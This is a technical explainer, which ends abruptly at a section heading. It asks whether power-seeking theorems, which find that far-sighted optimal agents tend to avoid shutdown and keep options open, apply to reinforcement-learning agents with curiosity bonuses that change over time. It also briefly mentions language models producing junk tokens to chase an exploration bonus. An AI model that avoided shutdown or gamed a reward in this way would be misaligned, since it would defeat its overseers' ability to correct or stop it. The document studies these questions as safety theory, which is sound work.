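# Do power-seeking theorems apply to agents whose intrinsic rewards change as they learn?

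## What is an intrinsic reward, and why does it change as the agent learns?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most rewards come from outside the agent, such as the score in a game or a mark for a correct answer. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as reaching a place it has not seen before or learning to predict something it used to get wrong. Researchers call the resulting behaviour curiosity. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods of this kind. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers was titled *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*. Boredom matters as much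 as curiosity because the agent stops earning intrinsic reward from a place once it has learned all it can there.

Does an agent whose intrinsic rewards change as it learns come to seek power, resources and its own continued operation, as some theorists say agents with fixed goals do? Theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues support the claim about fixed goals by showing that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay operational and keep options open. These theorems assume a fixed reward function, but curiosity rewards change, in quite different ways depending on their design.

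### States, policies and returns

The theorems and the curiosity methods share one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities that say how likely each next state is, given only the current state and the chosen action. A reward function attaches a number to each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each further step into the future. The return from step t is the discounted sum of what follows:

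G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) defines solving an MDP in the standard way, as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

An invented robot in a tiny building can be in the hall, in the workshop, or off (the numbers here are also invented). Off is a terminal state, meaning that no action leads out of it, and models of this kind use such a state to represent shutdown or death. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in the workshop and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Walking from the hall to the workshop and staying there earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Shuttling between the two rooms earns about 5.3, and pressing the off switch earns 0, so staying is optimal. A different reward function could make shutdown optimal. If each step spent off gave 2 and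 everything else gave 0, pressing the switch at once would earn 20.

Both of these reward functions are fixed, so a step into the workshop gives the same reward on the first visit and on the thousandth. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, has an extra input. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, write it as B(s, a, s′ | φ), where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, and φ whatever else the bonus depends on, such as visit counts, the weights of a neural network or a set of beliefs. We can call φ the learning state. The formula B stays the same, but the agent's own activity keeps updating φ, so the same step gives a different bonus each time. To an agent that cannot observe φ, the reward changes for no visible reason. Such a reward is called nonstationary, and whether adding φ to the agent's state removes the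 problem is a separate question.

### Rewards for reaching new states

The simplest learning state is a table of visit counts. On the nth visit to a state, the agent receives a count bonus of β/√n, where the constant β sets the bonus's weight against other rewards. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows, so the bonus tracks how unsure the agent can still be about the state.

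If this bonus replaces the workshop's fixed reward, the return from going there and staying falls from 10 to about 4.5. A planner that assumed the first bonus of 1 was permanent would overestimate this return by more than a factor of two. The bonus never reaches zero, so its undiscounted sum keeps growing with each visit and is about 199 after ten thousand visits.

A stricter version gives a reward of 1 on the first visit to a state and 0 on every later visit. Creus Castanyer and colleagues call it the salesman reward, after the travelling salesman who must visit every city once. Its learning state is the list of states the agent has visited. The most reward an agent can ever collect is the number of states it can reach, and once it has visited them all, the bonus is zero.

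Counting breaks down when the states are, say, camera images, because hardly any image recurs exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found a substitute. Their agent trains a density model, which assigns a probability to each image, and checks how far the probability of an image would rise if the model saw that image once more. With ρ for the probability before and ρ′ for the probability after, the pseudo-count is

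ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ),

the number of earlier visits that would account for a rise of just that size. If ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.03, the pseudo-count is 1.94, and the agent treats the image as one it has met about twice.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, walked for the next 250,000, and kept alternating. The pseudo-count for a successful crossing was almost zero at the first crossing and climbed during the walking periods. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited, because much of the picture is the same in both scenes. So when the learning state is a trained model rather than a table, the bonus for one state can fall while the agent is in another.

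### Rewards for failed predictions

Other bonuses do without counts and reward the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a forward model, a network that takes the current state and action and predicts what comes next, and it earns the size of the model's error. Schmidhuber had this idea too in 1991, and Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, gave it its best-known modern form. In their version the bonus is

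(η/2) · ‖x̂ − x‖²,

where x is a list of features that describes the next state, x̂ is the forward model's prediction of that list and η is a scaling constant. Suppose two features describe the workshop, the model predicts (0.2, 0.9), and the true values are (1.0, 0.3). The squared distance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so with η = 1 the step pays 0.5. Some training later the model predicts (0.9, 0.4), and the same step pays 0.01.

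The learning state consists of the forward model's weights, plus the weights of the network that produces the features if that network is still training. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that only the changes in the forward model are essential to the method, and they advise keeping the features as stable as possible. In a deterministic environment, if the forward model is large enough to represent the dynamics, its prediction error falls to zero once the agent has learned them.

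Randomness can keep the prediction error high even as the agent learns. Schmidhuber's example is a television showing white noise, where no model can predict the next picture however long the agent watches. Pathak and colleagues tried to exclude such noise by training a second network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it, and keeping only the features that help with this inference. This excludes leaves moving in a breeze, since they have nothing to do with the agent's actions, but it can still let in randomness that the agent causes.

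Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, dealt with noise by changing what the agent has to predict. A target network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains to reproduce those numbers on whatever the agent observes. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs. If the target gives (0.5, −0.2) for the workshop and the untrained predictor gives (0.1, 0.1), the bonus for the first look is 0.25. Once the predictor gives (0.4, −0.2), the bonus is 0.01. The target's output depends only on the observation, so each observation has one correct output for the predictor to learn.

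The learning state is the predictor's weights, and the bonus fades towards zero for anything that resembles what the agent has already observed. A good enough predictor might copy the target everywhere, so that even brand-new states gave no bonus. To check for this, the predictor was trained on images of handwritten digits, with many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that other digit fell as the number of training examples rose, and stayed high when it had seen few, as a novelty measure should.

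### Rewards for learning itself

In the same year, Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the fall in the error instead of the error itself. If e_n is the model's error on some event and e_{n+1} is its error on the same event after one more observation, learning progress is e_n − e_{n+1}. In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and a colleague used this principle to build an agent that seeks out states where it expects its squared error to drop. *Subjective functions* (2025) draws the lesson that an agent rewarded for improvement doesn't get stuck in unpredictable regions, unlike one rewarded for its current performance. But improvement was long hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to do it, which helps explain why plain prediction error became so popular.

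For example, a lamp in the robot's workshop flashes red or green at random, with a fixed chance of red that the robot does not know. The robot starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so it gives red a probability of 1/2. After the lamp flashes red once, the robot gives red a probability of 2/3. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines learning progress as how much updating the model increases the log probability it gives to what has just happened. With base-2 logarithms, the robot's learning progress is log₂(2/3) − log₂(1/2), or about 0.42 bits.

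The learning state is again the model's weights, but the bonus is computed by comparing the model before and after an update. The bonus need not fall steadily. If the model doesn't improve at first, learning progress starts near zero, rises once the model begins to learn, and fades as less remains to be learned. It can also turn negative when the model forgets. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) considers taking the absolute value, but warns that this could reward the agent for letting its predictions get worse.

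Information gain applies the same idea to beliefs. The agent holds a probability distribution over the ways the world might be and updates it after each observation. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. The robot's beliefs start evenly spread, and the first red flash shifts them towards lamps that favour red, by 0.28 bits. The learning state is the distribution itself. Once the beliefs have settled, another flash no longer changes them and the bonus is zero.

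*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures information gain slightly differently, as the fall in an uncertainty score, and proves that the gains along any path add up to the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. An agent with a finite amount to find out can therefore earn only a finite total, however long it runs, whereas the count bonus has no such limit.

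But the limit depends on what the beliefs are about. In Belikov's example of a fair die, if the agent's beliefs concern fixed facts, such as whether the die is loaded, the throws soon stop producing reward. If they concern the present state of the world, every throw makes the agent uncertain again about which face is up, and looking at the die removes that uncertainty. The reward then stays at about 2.6 bits per throw indefinitely, and Belikov calls the resulting behaviour "camping on a toy".

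### Paying for a change and paying for a level

Prediction-error rewards depend on how wrong the model currently is, while learning-progress and information-gain rewards depend on how much the model's knowledge changes. The two kinds of reward can be similar while a place is new to the agent, but they differ later. Suppose the workshop lamp is in fact equally likely to flash red or green. The table gives the reward for the next flash after the robot has seen no flashes, ten (five of each colour) and a hundred (fifty of each). The last three columns are in bits. Surprisal, a common form of prediction error, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.

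| Flashes seen so far | Count bonus | First-visit bonus | Surprisal | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.415 | 0.279 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

After a hundred flashes the robot knows nearly everything there is to know about the lamp, but its surprisal has not changed. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that expected surprisal equals information gain plus the entropy of the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. Between the first flash and the 101st, information gain falls from 0.28 bits to 0.007 while the noise term rises from 0.72 to 0.993, so the total stays at 1 bit.

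Random network distillation also rewards the agent according to the predictor's current error, but it uses a prediction problem designed so that this error can fall almost to zero. The lamp shows only two pictures, red and green, and the predictor can learn both.

It makes sense to group the count bonus with the bonuses that reward change, even though its formula depends on the level of the count. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for density models that never lower the probability of something they have just seen, information gain is at most the prediction gain (the rise in log-probability from seeing the item once more), and prediction gain is at most one over the pseudo-count and also at most one over its square root. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the pseudo-count bonus stays close to prediction gain but fades more slowly. The count bonus therefore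 gives too much reward late in learning. In the bottom row of the table, it is still 0.10 when learning progress is down to 0.014.

Exact information gain is usually too hard to compute, so real systems approximate it. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no bonus built from a finite number of a sequence model's predictions matches information gain exactly in every environment. Their best candidate measures how much better the model predicts the rest of an episode with a given observation than without it. This bonus includes an extra term that does not vanish with learning, because the current state helps to predict the next one even when the agent understands the environment completely.

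The other is rescaling. Both 2018 studies by Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, to keep the numbers in a range that the learning algorithm can handle. Belikov notes that when a designer normalises novelty against the current batch of episodes, the reward can keep ranking the episodes within each batch even as they all grow more alike. So a raw bonus may shrink towards zero while the reward the agent receives does not.

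### Intrinsic rewards in the training of language models

Researchers developed these bonuses with simulated robots and video games, and now also use them to train language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists six such methods. Four adapt random network distillation, Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module or pseudo-counts, and the other two are based on the model's own certainty about its answers. The survey also notes that nobody has yet compared the methods on a shared benchmark.

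The pseudo-count method comes from *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Almost no text recurs exactly, so a second network estimates the counts. Every time a state comes up, this network is trained to output a fresh list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1. It cannot predict the flips, so its best output is the average of all the lists it was trained on for that state. Each entry of that average has a square of 1 after one visit and an expected square of 1/n after n visits, so the squared output estimates one over the visit count. The second network's weights are the learning state.

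Zhang and colleagues average these estimates over the tokens of an answer, take the square root, and add the result, up to a cap, to the usual reward for a correct solution. On a seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose modestly, from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with one standard training algorithm and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent with another. A filter cancels the bonus for pointless repetition, stray code blocks and rare characters "generated solely to chase the bonus". The method also standardises the bonus within each group of answers to the same question, so the standardised bonuses would stay the same even if every raw bonus in a group shrank to a hundredth of its size.

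Some newer methods tie the bonus to the task. *ExTra* (2026) keeps a memory of past answers to each question and rewards correct answers for differing from them. Hu and colleagues train a model that uses a search tool, and reward each search for raising the probability the model gives to the right answer. Computing that reward requires knowing the right answer beforehand, so it is only partly intrinsic.

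The agent in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (Tian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the classic curious agent. It operates web applications through a browser, and a step earns 1 if it makes the application run code that has not yet run in that session, and 0 otherwise. This is the first-visit bonus with lines of code in place of rooms. The record of what has run survives when the browser returns to the start page, so the agent collects the easy rewards first and needs longer sequences of clicks to earn later ones. For training, the researchers let a general-purpose language model explore 86 applications, cut each episode off after its last rewarded step, and fine-tuned their own model to imitate the remaining steps. On ten applications it had never seen, the trained agent reached new code on an average of 20.7 of 50 steps, against 8.4 and 5.9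 for two other openly available agents of similar size. The researchers used the bonus to select training examples, and the finished agent works without receiving it.

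## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they assume?

The theorems grew out of an informal argument that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2012. They argued that some things are useful for nearly any goal, so an intelligent agent will probably pursue them whatever its goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, unchanged goals, resources, information, greater intelligence and open options.

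The weak spot is "nearly any goal". One of the reward functions for the robot in the previous section made switching off its best choice, and a theorem needs a way to count goals before it can treat that one as an exception. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supplied one, and most later theorems build on their model. (The paper reached its published form in 2021, which is the year other authors usually give for it.)

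### Adding up an agent's visits

Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP without its reward function. For each policy π and starting state s they compute a visit distribution, a list with one entry per state. Each entry adds up the agent's visits to that state, and a visit t steps ahead has weight γ^t:

f^{π,s}(γ) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t · E[e_{s_t}]

Here e_{s_t} is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step t and 0 everywhere else, and E is the average over random outcomes. The robot from the earlier example can now stand still in either room. It starts in the hall, and γ is 0.9.

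| Policy | Hall | Workshop | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the workshop and stay | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Shuttle between the rooms | 5.3 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Switch off | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Every row adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). In this model, the robot keeps "visiting" the off state forever, so it keeps collecting whatever reward that state has.

The value of a policy is V = f · r, the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. With a reward of 1 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere, walking there and staying is worth 9 and shuttling is worth 4.7. (The earlier figures of 10 and 5.3 gave full weight to the first step. Turner and colleagues give full weight to the starting state, which multiplies both totals by 0.9 and doesn't change the ranking.) Everything that follows depends on this formula. Because the visits depend only on the environment and the policy, and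 the rewards only on the state, a mathematician can keep the visits fixed and shuffle the rewards.

The third row, for shuttling, is a mixture of the two rows for staying on, with 47 per cent of the first and 53 per cent of the second. The value of shuttling therefore lies between the values of the other two policies, so no reward function can make it the single best policy. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated and leave them out when they compare options.

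### POWER

One common philosophical definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, Turner and colleagues take a probability distribution D over reward functions, work out the value V*_R(s, γ) that an optimal policy would get from state s under each reward function R, and average the results. They make two corrections. The agent has no control over the state it is already in, so they subtract R(s). The totals also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they rescale them:

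POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

POWER is written in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. It is the average reward per step an optimal agent could expect from here on if it did not yet know which reward function it would have.

The running example is a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state, and the other two lead through one-way doors into a left room and a right room, each with an entrance and two further places. The agent can stay in either place in the right room, but in only one in the left room, because it must leave the other immediately after entering. Each state's reward is drawn at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the left room, measured from the place where the agent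 can stay, POWER is 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with at least as much POWER. This ranking depends on the reward distribution D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

### Orbits, and what "most" means

To get around this, Turner and colleagues look at whole families of reward functions. A permutation changes which states get which rewards, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from it. The robot's reward of 1 for the workshop and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of three, since the 1 can go to the hall, the workshop or the off state. The robot has a reason to stay on under two of these reward functions and a reason to switch off under the third. A distribution over reward functions likewise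 has an orbit, and a single known reward function counts as a distribution with all its probability on that function.

A claim such as "action a is at least as likely to be optimal as action a′ for most reward functions" then means precisely that every orbit contains at least as many versions for which a does strictly better as versions for which a′ does. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit.

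This definition is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". It ignores indifferent versions, so the claim can hold in an orbit where nearly every version is indifferent. An even split is also enough. To show that a has an edge, the paper proves separately that the reverse claim fails, which it does when a offers a useful option that a′ has no counterpart for. The definition is stronger than the everyday meaning in one respect, because the claim must hold in every orbit. It gives the versions it counts equal weight, however unlikely a designer would be to write them, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that some versions may be likelier than others in practice.

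### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies this to a choice between two actions, a and a′, in some state s. Let F_a be the set of visit distributions open to an agent that takes a there, and F_a′ the set for a′. F_a contains a copy of F_a′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of F_a′ into a member of F_a. In that case, for most reward functions and at every discount rate:

- a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, provided that a′ never leads back to s;
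- a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions (or an action with identical effects).

The room to the right of the junction contains a copy of the room to the left. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping each left-room reward with its counterpart on the right makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favors going left can therefore be paired with a different one that favors going right, so at least as many favor right as left. The right room also has a second place to settle, so some reward functions that favor going right have no counterpart that favors going left.

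In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave a more everyday example. Someone who needs groceries can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say "I hate you". The rude caller has all the polite caller's options except the lift, so politeness is better for most goals. But Turner also called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one set of options has to fit exactly inside the other. The robot's building already fails the proviso about optimality. The robot can walk back from the workshop to the hall, and it can also be in the hall by standing still, without taking either of the actions being compared.

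An action that leads to more POWER is not always the better choice. In a small environment from Turner and colleagues, one road keeps three final destinations open and another keeps only two. With random rewards, the first road leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, yet the second is optimal two times in three because the first road's extra destination lies at the end of a detour. In the interview, Turner compared this to someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. An upgrade that added the last place would increase their power, but most people would have no reason to stop for it.

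### Where far-sighted agents end up

The result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future, which is the limiting case γ = 1. Such an agent's average reward depends only on its recurrent state distribution, the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. The robot could spend all its time in the hall, all of it in the workshop, half in each, or all of it switched off.

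Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′ (D here is a set of patterns, not a distribution over rewards). If D contains a copy of D′, and the two sets share no states with patterns outside them that could be best for some reward function, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′.

Corollary 6.14 follows by taking D′ to be a single state where the agent stays for ever and D to be everything else. No other patterns are left over, so the condition about shared states holds automatically. The only symmetry needed is one other state where the agent can settle. If the off state gives the robot its highest average reward, swapping the rewards of the off state and the workshop makes staying in the workshop give the highest average instead. So in every orbit, at least as many versions favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending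 up off. With two or more other places to settle, the reverse claim fails.

The corollary concerns where agents stay, not where they pass through. A robot that does not want to idle in the middle of a room can still cross the room. But nothing leads out of a terminal state, so an agent that does not want to end up there must never enter it. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that far-sighted optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that lacks the usual score. If the player is about to meet a ghost on the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, while every other direction leads to thousands of possible endings and loops.

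The results depend heavily on the details of the model. Filan asked what would happen if the game always ended on the same blank "game over" screen. Turner replied that average-reward agents would then have no particular tendency to stay alive, since dying early and dying late would lead to the same final state. Averaging reward over infinite time also gives no weight to rewards that fade away, as many curiosity bonuses do. Using agents that discount the future slightly helps only in part. Turner and his coauthors prove that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also seeks it at rates close enough to 1, but they leave open whether the same holds for optimality. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and they present resource gathering only as a conjecture.

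### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, asked how much of this depends on the agent being optimal. In their version of Pac-Man, the ghost either kills the player at once, or the player survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings.

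| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Does the player survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | No |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | No |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Yes |

Four of the six favour survival, because two of the three outcomes leave the agent alive. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

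The result also holds for players that don't maximise utility. One that seeks the lowest utility dies only in the two rows where the ghost is worth 0, so it also survives in four. A Boltzmann-rational player chooses at random, with better endings exponentially more likely. It survives with a probability of 0.7 per cent when the ghost is worth 10, 99.3 per cent when the ghost is worth 5, and almost 100 per cent when the ghost is worth 0, so survival is more likely than death in four of the six rows. A satisficer picks at random among the endings that are good enough, say those worth at least 3. It always survives in two rows and has an even chance in the other four. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two rows and less likely in none, which is enough for "most" under the definition.

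Changing the utilities can redirect the choices of all these players, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure with parameter θ, which might be a utility function, ends up in a set of outcomes X. By their Definition 3.3, the procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every preference for A into a preference for B. That is, for every θ, if f(B | θ) < f(A | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ). By Proposition 3.4, most parameters then favour B.

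Theorem 3.6 gives a number as well, under a more demanding condition called multiple retargetability. It needs n permutations that each turn every A-favouring version of θ into a B-favouring one. The new versions must be parameters that the procedure can actually have, and two different permutations must never produce the same version. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. The proof is a matter of counting:

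1. Pick any orbit and let k be the number of versions that favour A. For Pac-Man, with A as the ghost and B as the two fruits, k is 2.
2. Apply the first permutation to all k of them. A permutation never merges two different versions, so k different versions come out, and all of them favour B. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives the two cherry rows of the table.
3. Do the same with each of the other permutations. Swapping the ghost with the apple gives the two apple rows.
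4. No version appears on two of these lists, so the orbit has at least n × k versions that favour B. Here that is 2 × 2 = 4.

So B does at least as well as A in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. If the robot had a hundred rooms to settle in, switching off could earn strictly the highest average reward in at most one of every 101 versions of any reward function.

The proof does not rely on optimality, and it also covers procedures that ignore the parameter. A player that chooses its ending at random survives two times in three, and counts as retargetable because survival is already its more likely outcome. A player that always runs into the ghost, whatever its utilities, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli also show that any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes is retargetable, provided that B contains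 copies of A and the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. They apply the idea less formally to agents trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

### The assumptions, and which ones have gone

| Assumption in the original model | Where the proofs use it | After later work |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is finite and the agent observes all of it | A visit distribution is a finite list of states | Partly relaxed |
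| Reward is a fixed vector, with one number per state | Value is visits times rewards | Other parameters are possible, but they are fixed too |
| Policies are memoryless, so the action depends only on the current state | The agent's options are the visit distributions of such policies | Still in place, except that the environment may have a short memory |
| One set of options contains a copy of another | Every vote for A needs an opponent for B | Still in place |
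| The agent is optimal | The vote is about which action is optimal | Relaxed |
| The agent does not discount the future (shutdown result only) | Only long-run patterns count | Replaced by a high enough discount rate in one later theorem |

According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a blog post that came between versions of the paper, the earliest version of the theory covered only agents that do not discount the future, in deterministic environments, with each state's reward drawn independently from the same distribution. By the time of that post, the theory also allowed discounting and chance. It also covered environments in which the next state depends on the last few states, because redefining "state" turns them into ordinary MDPs. The published paper covers any distribution over reward vectors.

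Theorem 3.6 does not need a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli write that they do not see how to apply it when the environment is infinite and the agent observes only part of it. The theorem also still requires copies, and Turner and colleagues leave sets that are "almost similar" to future work. Turner told Filan that a tiny change to one transition probability should not invalidate the conclusion, but this is an unproved hunch.

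Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replaced "any reward function" with a set closer to practice, the goals that would have made the agent's behaviour in training optimal. They assume that training picks one of these goals at random. The agent then enters a new state, where it can either shut down or move on to other states. Neither the off state nor these other states appeared in training, so permuting their rewards never takes a goal out of the set. In this model the off state gives its reward once, and a state that the agent can keep returning to gives its reward V times, where V is the discounted number of visits. V is greater than 1 if the discount factor γ is high enough. In that case, if shutting down is optimal for some goal, the off state must have the larger reward, and swapping the two rewards makes it better for the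 agent to stay on. With n states of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted goals favour avoiding shutdown.

This is an advance, but it comes with its own simplifications. The two authors list the main ones: the agent learns a goal, the choice among goals is random, rewards are never negative, and no training state is reachable from the new one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) rightly points out that the result replaces an idealisation about optimal behaviour with one about goals compatible with training. The environment is still a finite MDP, and the learned goal is still a fixed vector. The proof depends on the goal being fixed, since it multiplies one unchanging reward by the number of visits.

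Other extensions change what the agent cares about. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* carries the results over from utility functions to preference orderings that obey the standard axioms of rational choice. Tarsney replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which the agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, and cares only about the final outcome. Each utility function is as likely as any of its permutations, so the orbit idea still applies. Tarsney finds that power is useful for most goals in this setting too, but that comparing the agent's options by their power often doesn't rank them. Turner said on AXRP that the tendency to seek power disappears if utility is defined over whole histories, so that any sequence of actions and observations can have any utility.

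### Intrinsic motivation as a fixed reward

Turner and colleagues study distributions over reward functions partly because designers may deploy a system "without knowing the exact form of e.g. the reward shaping … or intrinsic motivation". (Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning.) For intrinsic motivation, they cite Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus, which is based on prediction error.

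But the definition that follows the remark is a probability distribution over vectors with one number per state. The designers are uncertain which vector the agent has, but that vector never changes. Pathak and colleagues' bonus changes as the forward model trains, so a designer could know its formula perfectly and still be unable to write it as such a vector. The paper that contains the definition also includes an informal remark that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent satisfy its curiosity, but this is based on experiments by Burda and colleagues, not on any of the theorems.

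Suppose the robot receives the count bonus (1/√n) in each room, and its start in the hall counts as the first visit there. If it walks to the workshop and stays, its bonuses are 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50, 0.45 and so on. If it shuttles between the rooms, they are 1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.58, 0.58, because each room's bonus falls only when the robot is in that room. Staying in the hall is worse than either. Shuttling is therefore strictly better than staying in either room, which cannot happen under a fixed reward. This calculation is not in the paper, but it involves the kind of visit distribution that the paper sets aside as dominated.

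The restriction to memoryless policies also matters when rewards change as the agent learns. With a fixed reward it does no harm, because some memoryless policy is always optimal in an MDP. But a robot that starts in the middle of a corridor with a room at each end, and is rewarded only for its first visit to each room, should go to one room and then back through the middle to the other. A memoryless policy takes the same action every time the robot is in the middle, so it never visits both rooms unless it acts at random.

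Turner and Tadepalli removed the need for a state-based reward, since their parameter can be anything that permutations act on. But the parameter is an input to the decision procedure, and the theorem does not describe a parameter that changes as a result of the agent's own activity.

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 for power-seeking theorems with changing rewards found only theorems for fixed rewards. A result could exist under another name, though recent surveys also suggest there is none. Thorstad (2026), who doubts that the theorems support the larger fears about AI, lists the main ones in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and notes that all but one build on the model of Turner and colleagues. The exception, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is about how an agent divides resources among regions of its world. The closest formal work on change,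 *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), is about agents that do not resist shutdown and how fragile that behaviour is, not about rewards that change as the agent learns.

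## Can a changing reward be treated as a fixed one?

A curiosity bonus changes as the agent learns, but its formula stays the same. So it may be possible to redescribe the agent so that its reward is fixed, then apply the theorems to the new description. A theorist could freeze the bonus at its current value and let the agent replan after every step, treat the learning state as part of the world, or score the agent's whole history instead of each step. The calculations with robots and rooms here are original and combine published results.

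### Where the proofs stop

In the model of Turner and colleagues, a policy's value is its visits times the rewards (f · r), so two policies that make the same visits on average have the same value under every fixed reward function. Their values can differ if the reward includes a bonus that depends on the past.

Suppose the robot stands at a door that leads to two new rooms. Under one policy it tosses a coin, enters the room the coin picks and stays there. Under the other it tosses the coin again before every step. With γ = 0.9, and counting from the moment it enters a room, the robot makes 5 discounted visits to each room on average under either policy, so any fixed reward for each state would give both policies the same expected return. The first-visit bonus gives them different returns. The robot that stays put earns only 1. The robot that keeps tossing earns another 1 when the coin first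 sends it to the other room, which is worth 0.82 on average after discounting, so its total is 1.82.

Under a count bonus, the proofs fail at an early step. They hold f fixed and swap the entries of r, but a state has no single entry to swap. Its reward shrinks with each visit (1, 0.71, 0.58 and so on), so what the agent collects there depends on when it visits.

The proofs also consider only memoryless policies, and a changing bonus can make all of them suboptimal, as in the corridor with a room at each end. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the reward differs between odd and even steps. The best policy alternates accordingly, but an agent that sees only its current state cannot tell whether a step is odd or even. They describe an agent with a changing bonus as facing a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see something that helps determine its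 rewards. Such a problem may have no optimal memoryless policy. They add that researchers usually pair count bonuses with learning algorithms designed to settle on a memoryless policy anyway.

### Freezing the bonus at each moment

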